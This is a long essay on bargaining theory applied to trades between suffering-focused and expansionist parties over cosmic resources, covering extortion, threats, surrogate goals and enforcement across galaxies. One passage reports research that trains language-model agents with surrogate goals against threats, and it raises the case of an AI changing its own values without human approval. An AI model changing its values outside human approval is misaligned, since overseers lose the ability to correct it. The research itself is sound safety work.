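A bargaining problem consists of the agreements that two parties could reach and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach none. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the agreements. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives compact definitions of two well-known rules. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values of an agreement to the two parties, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the values of having no agreement. The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the agreement with the largest product of gains:

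(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

The product is zero if either party gains nothing, so the rule avoids agreements that leave one side hardly better off.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum gain. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain from any agreement the other party would still accept.

Nash's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It picks an agreement that cannot be changed to help one party without hurting the other. It treats parties in identical positions identically. Its choice does not depend on the units in which each party measures value. Its choice also stays the same if some of the agreements it did not pick are removed from the options. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the last condition with a different one. Roughly, if new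 possibilities raise the most that one party could get whatever the other party demands, the first party must not end up with less. They proved that only one rule meets the new set of conditions.

People disagree about how to compare an hour of agony with an hour of joy, but the condition about units means that neither rule requires them to agree. It also means that a party gets no better terms by caring more. Someone who thinks the suffering at stake matters a million times more than the other side's happiness will get the same deal as someone who thinks it matters slightly more. The terms depend on what each side could do without a deal. Tomasik sums this up as "might makes right" and accepts it as unavoidable.

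One could instead put both parties' values on a common scale and choose the agreement with the highest total. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues against this approach and suggests that the Nash solution may be a good Schelling point, an outcome that people can settle on because it stands out. Bargainers need a Schelling point because, if each side makes one final demand, any division of the gains can be stable. A side that asked for less would get less, and a side that asked for more would prevent a deal. But experiments have not consistently found that people bargain as either rule predicts.

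### Tomasik's example

Tomasik applies the Nash solution to the dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. Each side scores 100 if it gets everything it wants and 0 if the other side does. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight and the welfarists 20%, so the disagreement point is 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists score *W*, the ecologists can score at most 100 − *W*²/100. The ecologists therefore lose little from the first concessions, giving up only 4 points to let the welfarists have 20.

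| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.2 | 6 | 13.2 | 79 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 | 8.4 | 118 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

Tomasik calculates the product at intervals of two points and puts the Nash solution at around 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. The exact figures are 33.3 and 88.9. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 33.5 and 88.8, so in this case it hardly matters which rule the parties follow.

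### A bargain over safeguards

Another invented example fits a strong negative utilitarian party that trades territory for safeguards. Of 100 units of resources, a linear expansionist owns 90 and gets 1 point of output from each. The suffering-focused party owns the other 10 and keeps them idle. Each unit in use also produces 1 point of suffering, measured on a separate scale. Without a deal, there are 90 points of output and 90 points of suffering.

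In the deal, the party hands over its 10 units, and the expansionist adopts safeguards on all 100 that remove a fraction *a* of the suffering. The safeguards cost the expansionist a share *k* × *a* of its output. If *k* is 0.15, removing all the suffering would cost 15% of output, and removing half of it would cost 7.5%. The deal leaves

output = 100 × (1 − *k* × *a*)

suffering = 100 × (1 − *a*)

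Subtracting the 90 points that each side would have without a deal gives the gains:

expansionist's gain = 10 − 100 × *k* × *a*

suffering-focused party's gain = 100 × *a* − 10

The party gains only if *a* is above 0.1, because the safeguards must first make up for the ten units that have come into use. The expansionist gains only if *a* is below 0.1/*k*, which is two-thirds when *k* is 0.15.

| Share of suffering removed | Output | Suffering | Expansionist's gain | Party's gain | Product |
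|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5 | 90 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 97 | 80 | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| 30% | 95.5 | 70 | 5.5 | 20 | 110 |
| 38.3% | 94.25 | 61.7 | 4.25 | 28.3 | 120.4 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 40 | 100 |
| 66.7% | 90 | 33.3 | 0 | 56.7 | 0 |

The product is zero at both limits and peaks halfway between them, so the Nash solution is an *a* of about 0.38. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the same, because the expansionist could gain at most 8.5 and the party at most 56.7, and each gets exactly half of its maximum when *a* is 0.383. Suffering falls from 90 points to about 62. To achieve the same reduction without safeguards, the party would have to acquire another 28 units and leave them idle.

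The two rules give different answers if the safeguards reduce output by less. When *k* is 0.05, removing all the suffering reduces output by only 5%, which leaves the expansionist with 95 points, 5 more than without a deal. The product of gains rises all the way to full removal, where it is 5 × 90, or 450, so the Nash solution removes all the suffering.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, full removal is lopsided, because the party would get 100% of its maximum gain of 90 and the expansionist only 53% of its maximum of 9.5. Setting the two fractions equal gives

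(10 − 5*a*) / 9.5 = (100*a* − 10) / 90

which works out at an *a* of about 0.71. Each side then gets 68% of its maximum. Moving from there to full removal would raise the party's gain by 47% and lower the expansionist's by 22%, which is a good exchange by Nash's standard. Each side would have a reason to argue for the rule that favours it, and nothing in the mathematics decides between them.

These calculations assume that each further reduction in suffering lowers output by as much as the last. People would more likely start with the safeguards that lower output least. Suppose removing all the suffering still lowers output by 15%, but the loss rises with the square of *a*, so that removing half lowers output by only 3.75%. The Nash solution then removes 51% of the suffering instead of 38%, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution removes 53%. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect that some methods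 cause great suffering while saving their users almost nothing, so the original calculations may underestimate what a small party could get.

### What the party should sell

In the example, the party gives up everything it owns. This is better for it than keeping five units idle and accepting weaker safeguards. When *k* is 0.15, each point of output that the expansionist sacrifices to safeguards removes about 6.7 points of suffering. If the party hands over one more unit, the expansionist can sacrifice one more point of output and be no worse off. The new unit could add at most 1 point of suffering, so the exchange removes at least about 5.7 points on net. The party should therefore hand over all its idle territory before it gives up any safeguard it could have had instead.

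This is true whenever *k* is below 1. Leaving a unit idle amounts to a safeguard with a *k* of 1, since it removes all the unit's suffering and all its output. Any safeguard with a lower *k* sacrifices less output for the same reduction in suffering. If *k* is 1 or more, no value of *a* suits both sides, and the party should keep its territory.

The party might still want to keep a unit or two for research. When *k* is 0.05, handing over 4.7 units would fully compensate the expansionist for removing all the suffering, so a party that bargained hard could keep the rest. It would also have to trust the safeguards, because it would be giving up territory it controls in return for a promise.

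The next table gives the share of suffering removed for parties of different sizes. Where the two rules differ, the Nash figure comes first.

| Share of resources the party owns | *k* = 0.15 | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 10.5% | 50.5% |
| 5% | 19% | 52.5% | 100% or 85% |
| 10% | 38% | 100% or 71% | 100% or 92.5% |

The share of output needed for safeguards matters about as much as the party's size. A party with 1% of the resources can remove half the suffering if full safeguards take 1% of output, but hardly any if they take 15%. Such a party would gain more from research that lowers this share than from acquiring a few more galaxies.

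Nobody knows what share suffering-focused people might own. Forethought guesses that if one person in *N* has a particular kind of altruistic preference, such people might make up about ten in *N* of those with roughly linear preferences, because most people who care about the far reaches of space today are altruists. If the same were true of suffering-focused people, and they were one in a thousand of the population, they could be one in a hundred of those bargaining over distant galaxies. Forethought also warns that many more people may develop linear preferences once they are rich enough to satisfy their other wants.

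### When the party has nothing to sell

The expansionist makes concessions to get ten units because it could not otherwise use them. If the suffering-focused party cannot keep others out, the expansionist can wait and take the territory. The disagreement point is then 100 points of output and 100 of suffering, and any safeguard would leave the expansionist worse off than no deal.

A party that might lose its territory can still bargain for less suffering. Let *g* be the probability that the party could keep its ten units out of use, and suppose that the expansionist would get them otherwise. Without a deal, both expected output and expected suffering are 100 − 10*g*. When *k* is 0.15, the Nash solution then removes a fraction 0.383 × *g* of the suffering. A party with a 40% chance of holding its territory gets about 15% of the suffering removed, compared with 38% if it were certain to hold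 it. Money spent on guarding the territory can therefore pay off even if the party intends to sell it.

The expansionist also has to regard the territory as wasted. Suppose a weak negative utilitarian owns the ten units and would fill them with carefully protected happy lives. An expansionist who wants as many happy lives as possible, whoever creates them, already counts those lives as a gain and has little reason to buy the territory. A strong negative utilitarian actually prefers to leave it idle, and so has more to offer. Someone who left territory idle only to be paid for using it would be making a threat, which raises other problems.

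### Chances instead of territory

Nobody owns a galaxy at present, but each side has some chance of controlling the future. Tomasik points out that for parties that value resources linearly, a probability *p* of winning everything is equivalent to owning a fraction *p* of it. In the worked example, if the suffering-focused party has a 10% chance of controlling all 100 units and the expansionist has a 90% chance, expected output and expected suffering are both 90. The disagreement point and both solutions are the same as before. A party could therefore trade a 10% chance of stopping expansion for the safeguards it would get in exchange for ten units.

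If the expansionist dislikes risk, the equivalence no longer holds and the suffering-focused party gets a better deal. Suppose the expansionist values output by its square root. It then considers a 90% chance of 100 points only as good as a certain 81. With *k* at 0.15, the Nash solution removes about 69% of the suffering, almost twice as much as when the suffering-focused party owns ten units. If the suffering-focused party is instead the one that dislikes risk, because it thinks twice as much suffering is more than twice as bad, it will accept weaker safeguards to avoid the gamble.

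Both sides also have to agree on the odds. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to a war, with terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. Two evenly matched bull seals, for instance, could split a harem of 100 cows without a fight. Tomasik suggests that animals often fight anyway because the odds are hard to judge, and that human groups may overestimate or exaggerate their own strength. If the expansionist thinks the suffering-focused party has a 2% chance of winning, and that party thinks it has a 20% chance, they may not find terms that both accept.

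The party also has to decide when to bargain. Tomasik compares a young movement to a startup that has to choose between selling now and waiting for a higher price. He thinks concern for wild animals could grow a lot, so he would not settle early for small concessions. But waiting is risky because the movement may shrink.

Forethought gives a reason to settle early. People who are not yet rich have many wants that modest resources would satisfy, so a bargain struck now could give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they may value each additional unit of resources as much as the one before, which would make them harder to satisfy. The choice between settling early and waiting depends on whether the suffering-focused party's strength grows faster than the expansionists' demands.

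### Uses that serve both sides

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade is much less likely to benefit both sides when both value resources linearly (*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, 2025). Both parties in the worked example have linear values, since each point of output is worth the same to the expansionist and each point of suffering is equally bad to the suffering-focused party. Both still gain from trade, and when *k* is 0.05, the Nash solution gives the suffering-focused party everything it wants.

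Tomasik illustrates the difference with an example. One party wants as many paperclips as possible and has a two-thirds chance of winning control of all the metal. The other wants staples and has a one-third chance. If each piece of metal can become only one or the other, neither gains by splitting the metal two to one, because each values its guaranteed share the same as its chance of winning everything. But if somebody designs a staple that holds paperclips inside it, the staple makers can offer to include paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the metal, and both sides gain.

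Forethought doubts that such hybrid goods help much between parties with linear views, because each party wants something very specific. This doesn't apply to a strong negative utilitarian, who considers every use of a star that involves no suffering equally good, whether it produces bliss, mathematics or nothing at all. The expansionist can therefore choose whichever painless use produces the most happiness. If the best design of any kind yields 100 units of happiness per star and the best painless design yields 97, the expansionist gives up only 3% of the happiness by removing all the suffering.

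In the worked example, *k* measures how poorly a single use of resources serves both sides. When *k* is 0, happy lives without suffering are as good for the expansionist as anything else it could build, and when *k* is 1, the two sides conflict directly.

The gains from trade also depend on how much each side owns at the start. Forethought considers two people who each control a galaxy, one of whom wants pleasure and the other freedom. Even if they find a society that is 99.999% as good as the best possible on both views, each gets the value of about two galaxies instead of one, so trade can at most double what they have. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred such parties and one use of the resources that suited them all. This limit of two applies to equal owners, whereas a party with a tenth of the resources can gain up to tenfold. The suffering-focused party gains that much when it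 gets full removal, because without a deal its territory would prevent only 10 of a possible 100 points of suffering. The expansionist's output rises only from 90 to 95.

Happy lives without suffering are not always a good hybrid. Painful penalties might train the software a civilisation runs on far more effectively than any painless method, in which case *k* could be large. It could also be large for expansionists who want wild nature or ordinary human lives, with the suffering these include.

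An antifrustrationist may also reject the hybrid, objecting even to lives without pain. Safeguards may not prevent some causes of suffering, such as wars between distant settlers. If no safeguard could remove more than 10% of the suffering, the party would not gain by selling all ten units, however little the safeguards cost.

Moorhouse suggests, in reply to a comment on the post, that even linear parties might gain more when there are many of them, because each has more opportunities to trade. He says he has not thought this through. Forethought later developed a different argument that large numbers help, based on goods that many people want a little.

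### Many owners who each care a little

Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together, so he cares a million times less about any one peasant. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, so a noble values giving a coin away only a hundredth as much as keeping it. But if all the nobles give one coin each, the peasants receive a thousand coins, which each noble values ten times as much as the one he lost. Every noble can therefore oppose giving on his own but favour a tax on all nobles. Forethought notes that Milton Friedman made a similar point about private charity in 1962.

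Forethought extends the idea to cosmic resources. In its illustration, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each cares five billion times as much about copies of themselves as about a good that everybody values, such as flourishing new civilisations. Acting separately, they spend nothing on the shared good. If they can bind one another to contribute, each dollar a person gives brings in ten billion dollars, and they spend $99 trillion on it. A single ruler with the same preferences would spend nothing on it, because nobody else would match the contribution.

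Preventing suffering could be a shared good of this kind, as it was for the million galaxy owners described earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only ninety people own the expansionist's territory, one unit each. Each would give up 0.1% of a unit's output to keep suffering out of any one unit, whether their own or someone else's. As before, removing all the suffering reduces output by 15%, and the suffering-focused party has ten units to offer.

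| Arrangement | Output per owner | Loss from concern about suffering | Value to each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Full safeguards, no payment | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Full safeguards, with the ten units shared out | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |

The owners' mild concern and the ten units are together enough to secure full safeguards, which everybody prefers to no deal. Neither is enough alone. Without the units, each owner would lose 15% of their output and gain the equivalent of 9%. Owners who cared only about output would remove at most two-thirds of the suffering in exchange for the units.

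The free-rider problem remains. An owner who refuses the safeguards while everyone else adopts them keeps a full unit of output and regrets only their own unit's suffering, which leaves them with 0.999 instead of 0.94. The party would have to offer each owner about 0.175 of a unit if it approached them one by one. Its ten units would then secure safeguards from 57 owners, and 33 points of suffering would remain. A law that bound all ninety owners could remove all the suffering for the same ten units.

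Contracts that take effect only if enough people sign are an alternative to a law, but Forethought's modelling suggests they would often fail. In one example, a thousand people each value the shared good at 1% of their private one, and each signer pays a dollar if at least 90% sign. Each signer would get back nine times what they paid, yet the contract succeeds only about a third of the time, because everybody hopes that enough others will sign. With 100 million people who each value the shared good at 0.001% of the private one, each would gain $900 for a dollar, but the chance of success is about one in 100,000. Requiring everyone to sign removes the temptation to leave it to others but lets a single stubborn or confused person block the deal. Forethought therefore currently favours governments that can tax people.

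On this argument, a suffering-focused party does best when many people share power under a government that can bind them all. Without such a government, dividing power achieves nothing in the example, because no owner adopts the safeguards alone. It can even do harm if people's private wants have diminishing returns, because a single ruler satisfies those wants quickly and has more left for shared goods than many separate owners would.

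People may also be less responsive than the model assumes to how much good their money does. Forethought observes that they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. If they spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral aims regardless, coordination will not increase that share. A commenter on *Moral public goods* argues that people who truly wanted a world without extreme poverty would try harder to organise joint funding, and suspects that donors mostly want to see themselves as good. Another reader disagrees, arguing that public goods usually require the state to use force. Similarly, the ninety owners say they dislike suffering in other people's galaxies, but they might not accept a 15% tax.

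The earlier argument for restraint, that a party's choice is evidence of what similar parties elsewhere will choose, could also solve the free-rider problem without a government or a contract. An owner who accepted it could not expect to benefit from everyone else's safeguards while refusing to adopt their own. Forethought thinks that even a weak correlation between choices might be enough if there are enough agents, but its writers disagree about how large the effect would be. An expansionist who accepted the argument might adopt safeguards without payment, and the suffering-focused party could then spend its ten units on something else.

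## Extortion, perverse incentives and the keeping of agreements

Either side can get better terms from a bargain by making the outcome without a deal worse for the other. An expansionist could threaten to create suffering unless it receives concessions. People who care about suffering above all else are more vulnerable to this threat than most. Even a bargain made honestly can fail later if nobody can check what distant settlers are doing.

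### Threats and offers

A conditional threat has the same structure as an ordinary offer, since in both someone says they will do one thing if you agree and another if you refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. The usual way to tell threats from offers is to compare the outcome of refusing with some baseline. A passer-by who refuses the robber ends up worse off than normal, while a customer who turns down a holiday package just goes without the holiday.

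It is often unclear which baseline to use when distinguishing a threat from an offer. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with how anybody ought to treat him. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one. Alan Wertheimer asks whether refusal would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate their rights.

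Suppose an expansionist already runs painful software around a thousand stars and proposes to stop in return for a galaxy. This resembles the slave owner's proposal, except that the expansionist makes it to the suffering-focused party rather than to the victims. The software may not violate any of that party's own rights, so Wertheimer's test doesn't clearly apply. One can think that the expansionist ought to stop for nothing and still think the deal worth accepting. That decision depends more on the predictive baseline, which is what the expansionist would otherwise do. Accepting prevents suffering if the expansionist would have carried on, but it encourages others to start running such software if the expansionist did so to get a galaxy.

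### Why suffering-focused parties are exposed

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a simple threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Carrying out the threat would cost Bob twenty times as much as it would cost Alice.

An extortionist could do far more harm to a suffering-focused party than to Bob, relative to the resources spent. Suffering may take few resources to create, and on most suffering-focused views it can get worse without limit. Bob could also protect his money by moving it out of Alice's reach, but a suffering-focused party has no such defence, because it cares about suffering everywhere, including on territory it will never own.

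Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's work on compromise, argue that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. This could happen on views that give suffering extra weight, or that limit how much good can count but not how much bad can. It could also happen on views that weigh happiness and suffering equally, if suffering takes fewer resources to create than the happiness needed to make up for it.

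The earlier hundred-unit example gives a sense of the scale. Each unit in ordinary use produced 1 of happiness and 0.02 of suffering. Suppose one of the hundred units instead goes to carrying out threats and produces 10 of suffering and no happiness.

| | No executed threats | One unit spent on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100 | 99 |
| Suffering | 2 | 11.98 |
| Value to a classical utilitarian | 98 | 87 |
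| Value on the weak view, *k* = 10 | 80 | −21 |
| Value on the strong view | −2 | −12 |

The classical utilitarian loses about a ninth of the value, while the weak negative utilitarian goes from welcoming this civilisation to wishing it did not exist. The figure of 10 is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how many threats people would carry out. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into the subject deeply. They add that little has been written about it publicly, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

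Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats. A strong negative utilitarian who gave in would lose the stars they had hoped to trade for safeguards.

### Paying for restraint

Some people might announce harmful plans that they never meant to carry out. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, sets out Nozick's two tests for what he called unproductive exchanges. The buyer would be no worse off if the seller did not exist, and the buyer gets relief only from something that would not have threatened them if nobody could sell such relief. Blackmail meets both tests when the blackmailer would otherwise have kept the secret.

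A strong negative utilitarian would usually be better off if the expansionist did not exist, so nearly every payment for restraint meets the first condition. Whether a payment meets the second depends on whether the expansionist would have had the same plan if payment were impossible. Nozick would ban unproductive exchanges, while Wysocki would ban only fraudulent ones, in which the seller lies about what they intend to do. Wysocki's rule would permit blackmail by someone who really would reveal the secret if nobody paid, so it would give a suffering-focused party little protection against sincere extortion.

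Paying owners to drop feigned plans wastes money, even if the plans frighten nobody. Suppose ten owners really intend to run painful computations, each causing 1 unit of suffering, and the party can afford to pay only ten owners to abstain. If the payments attract another forty owners with feigned plans, and the party cannot tell them apart, its payments will prevent an average of 2 units of suffering instead of 10. Some of the forty may then carry out their plans so that people will believe them next time.

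Paying an owner not to destroy something can fail even when everyone knows what the owner wants. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2011) models a forest whose owner would gain by cutting it down and a buyer who would lose more than the owner gained. The buyer is content as long as the trees are standing, so they would rather pay next year than now. The owner will wait only if payment is likely. If the buyer were certain to pay, the owner would always wait, and the buyer could safely put off paying. Unless the two act at random, the only stable outcome in the model is that the buyer never pays and the owner always cuts.

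Suppose cutting is worth 40 to the owner, losing the forest costs the buyer 100, the price is 60, and both value next year's gains at 90% of this year's. Ignoring the cost of guarding the forest, Harstad's model has a random equilibrium in which the buyer has a 22% chance of paying each year and an unpaid owner has a 13% chance of cutting. The forest has about a 31% chance of eventually being cut, even though an immediate sale would benefit both. If cutting becomes worth 50 at the same price, the buyer's yearly chance of paying rises to 56%.

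An owner who hopes for payment has an extra reason to make destruction more profitable. An expansionist could likewise respond to the prospect of payment by developing harmful uses for its stars. Harstad recalls a legend in which a woman offered nine books of prophecy to a king of Rome. He refused her price until she had burned six, then paid the full amount for the other three.

The failure is less severe if a single buyer has some bargaining power. In that version of the model, the buyer is certain to pay the lowest price the owner will accept. But the problem returns with several buyers, and more buyers lead to faster cutting. Suffering-focused groups would therefore do better to negotiate together.

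They could also offer compensation that is useless to pretenders, such as a free painless algorithm, which helps a company that needs one but gives nothing to an owner who only claimed to want the painful version. Or they could compensate only for ending practices that were in use before some past date, though this works only if nobody expected the compensation.

### When a promise to stop obstructing is a threat

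The same tests apply to the suffering-focused party when it offers to stop opposing expansion. If it opposes settlement sincerely, through votes and published arguments, ending its campaign in return for safeguards is an ordinary offer, because the expansionist would have faced that opposition anyway. But if the party started the campaign only to get concessions for ending it, it has made a threat.

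A party that accepts the practical case for cooperation can therefore honestly ask for only small concessions in return for not fighting. Sincerity alone does not keep an offer from being a threat. A group that truly intended to sabotage spacecraft would still be making a threat if it offered to stop in return for concessions, because it has no right to sabotage them.

Claiming territory raises a similar question. David Zimmerman describes an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the worker would have better options without the employer's interference. A party that rushed to claim galaxies just to make an expansionist buy them would be much like this employer. A strong negative utilitarian who wants the galaxies empty has a better defence. However, any owner keeps others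 out, and no law yet settles who is entitled to a galaxy.

Some definitions of coercion would rule out nearly all of these bargains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mentions Michael Gorr's view that if Jones disapproves of Smith watching television, and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee, the proposal is coercive. By that standard, an expansionist who sold safeguards and a campaigner who sold silence would each be coercing the other. It seems more useful to ask whether people would have acted the same way without the prospect of payment, and whether they had a right to. A suffering-focused party has a selfish reason to apply these tests strictly to itself, since it would probably do badly in a world where threats were normal.

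### Refusing to pay, and banning threats

The simplest defence against extortion is a commitment never to give in. If everybody believes it, nobody gains by making threats. But potential threateners have to learn of the commitment before they commit themselves to a threat, and they have to believe that the party that made it would let them create suffering. A negative utilitarian who judges each case separately would often give in, so refusal has to be a fixed rule.

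A rule of refusing all such demands can also do more harm than giving in. Suppose giving in leads to twenty demands, and each time the party hands over stars that then produce 1 unit of suffering, for a total of 20. If refusing reduces this to two threats, but the threatener carries out one of them and causes 50 units, refusing has the worse result. A rule against ever trading resources for restraint would also prevent honest deals over safeguards.

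Commitments can also conflict with each other. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If there is a delay before each can check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. A promise to back down after discovering a clash would encourage the other side to demand more. Over interstellar distances, such delays would last years or longer.

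A law against threats would spare each party from defending itself. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which might help with enforcement. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that it would be stable. People who expect to gain from threats would want something in return for giving them up. Legislators would also need a definition that covered extortion but allowed hard bargaining and the threats of prosecution that laws depend on.

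A ban on creating severe suffering for any reason would apply equally to a threatener, a careless company and an owner with a feigned plan, so nobody would need to establish motive. Other people would also have reasons to support it. In the example above, the classical utilitarian lost about 11 points to executed threats and should accept any rule that would prevent them with a smaller loss. The best time to agree on such a rule is before expansion begins, while everyone is within reach of the same courts. After that, enforcement would depend on inspectors being able to find suffering in software and on somebody having the power to act on their findings.

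### Making executed threats harmless

Another approach is to try to ensure that nobody suffers if negotiations fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first account of them in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a surrogate goal. Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she carried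 out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

A suffering-focused party could give its agents a similar concern about some event that hurts nobody. It might still lose stars to extortion, but a failed negotiation would not have to cause any suffering.

The method works only if Alice believes that the agent has the surrogate goal and if burning the money costs her no more than running the advertisements. If the agent cares equally about both, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless threat, so DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. The method doesn't help against somebody who wants the suffering for its own sake.

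Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language models using 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with a harmless surrogate threat to burn money. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it to respond in the same way to both threats worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary one, and responded in a fresh context. When money burning came up without any threat, the three-step method changed the model's behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were old by 2026. The scenarios were also simple, since the model could only give in or refuse. Real targets can respond in other ways, and it may then be unclear which response to the surrogate threat matches which response to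 the ordinary one.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have behaved. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. The table gives the first player's score, then the second's.

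| Choices | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new score is halfway between the old score and 5, so the players have the same reasons for each choice and should play as before. Neither has to reveal what they expected to happen in the original game. This matters because both have a reason to lie about it, as when a player of Chicken claims to be determined to dare.

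To achieve the better scores, the players must make promises that neither can break. If both dare, for instance, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, they use an option that gives one player 8 points and the other none, and then share the points. In this game, they therefore also need a way to transfer value. Sharing points is harder with a strong negative utilitarian, who can be compensated only by reducing suffering.

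DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, also discusses simulated conflict. Two sides that failed to agree would simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. The simulation would have to be abstract, since a detailed one might contain soldiers who suffer. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies bargaining programs that renegotiate after a clash. DiGiovanni explains that, under certain conditions, renegotiation leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side. That is a weak guarantee for a suffering-focused party if the other side demands to use every star without safeguards.

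The main worry is that parties will demand more if a breakdown in bargaining is harmless, perhaps 60% instead of 50%. DiGiovanni considers requiring each party to make the same demands as it would if the other had refused to take part. A second condition requires the demands it would have made if it had known of the refusal in advance. It is unclear whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, parties may have to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. Even a sensible rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting such goals, for example after a war that had killed all the humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that very limited capacity is holding back its work on these questions.

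### Inspection across galaxies

An agreement between galaxies would be very slow to enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Signals carrying the most distant representatives would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to return. Tomasik estimates that a trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds. On Ord's figure, neighbouring groups of galaxies lose contact after 150 billion years, which would allow fewer than 1,400 rounds even if the distances did not grow before then. A congress for the Milky Way alone would need only about 100,000 years per round.

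Inspectors could travel as signals too, but the owner of the galaxy they visited could destroy them or hide what was running there. Tomasik suggests that each owner might have to prove to the next congress that they had not hampered the inspectors, but he doubts that anyone could check the proof. An owner who broke the rules just after an inspection might face no penalty for millions of years.

Tomasik thinks it might work better to put members of every faction in every galaxy, so that they could bargain and watch one another locally. For a suffering-focused party, a small presence everywhere could be worth more than a large territory of its own. The arrangement fails if one faction wipes out the others in some galaxy, because outsiders might not find out, and any police force would arrive far too late.

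Because of these difficulties, Tomasik favours settling terms before the first probes leave, while everybody can still inspect the common payload on the ground. But his doubts about preserving goals for billions of years apply to safeguards too. He expects beings in galaxies that do not communicate to develop different beliefs and values, which could eventually lead to conflict. Shulman's point about error correction only partly answers this, because a computer can preserve the words "do not cause suffering" perfectly while the minds that read them change their views about what suffers.

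### After the party has given up its resources

In the worked bargain, the party handed over all ten of its units in exchange for safeguards that removed 38% of the suffering. It would then have nothing left to withhold if the expansionist broke its promise, which is an extreme form of Ord's problem of factual trust.

The deal can be worthwhile even if the safeguards are unreliable. Let *h* be the share of the expansionist's future computing done under working safeguards. Expected suffering is then 100 − 38.3*h*, compared with 90 if the party keeps its units idle, so the party gains if *h* is above about 0.26. If value drift ended the safeguards after the first tenth of the computing, the party would have done better to keep its stars, provided its own guards did not also drift.

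Keeping one unit to support inspectors could therefore be worthwhile. If the party sold only nine units, the Nash solution would leave 64.5 units of suffering instead of 61.7, assuming full compliance. If *h* would otherwise be 50%, the inspectors would only have to raise it to about 53% to make up the difference.

The party could also hand over its territory in stages, as the expansionist proved that the safeguards were working, and so keep some influence until the last transfer. Leasing the stars would preserve this influence for longer, but only if the party could take them back from a settled civilisation that wanted to stay. In Harstad's model, leasing a forest is better than buying it when a distant buyer would find it expensive to guard, because the local owner goes on guarding it. This reasoning applies to keeping a galaxy unused, but not to safeguards, because the party would need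 to monitor the local owner.

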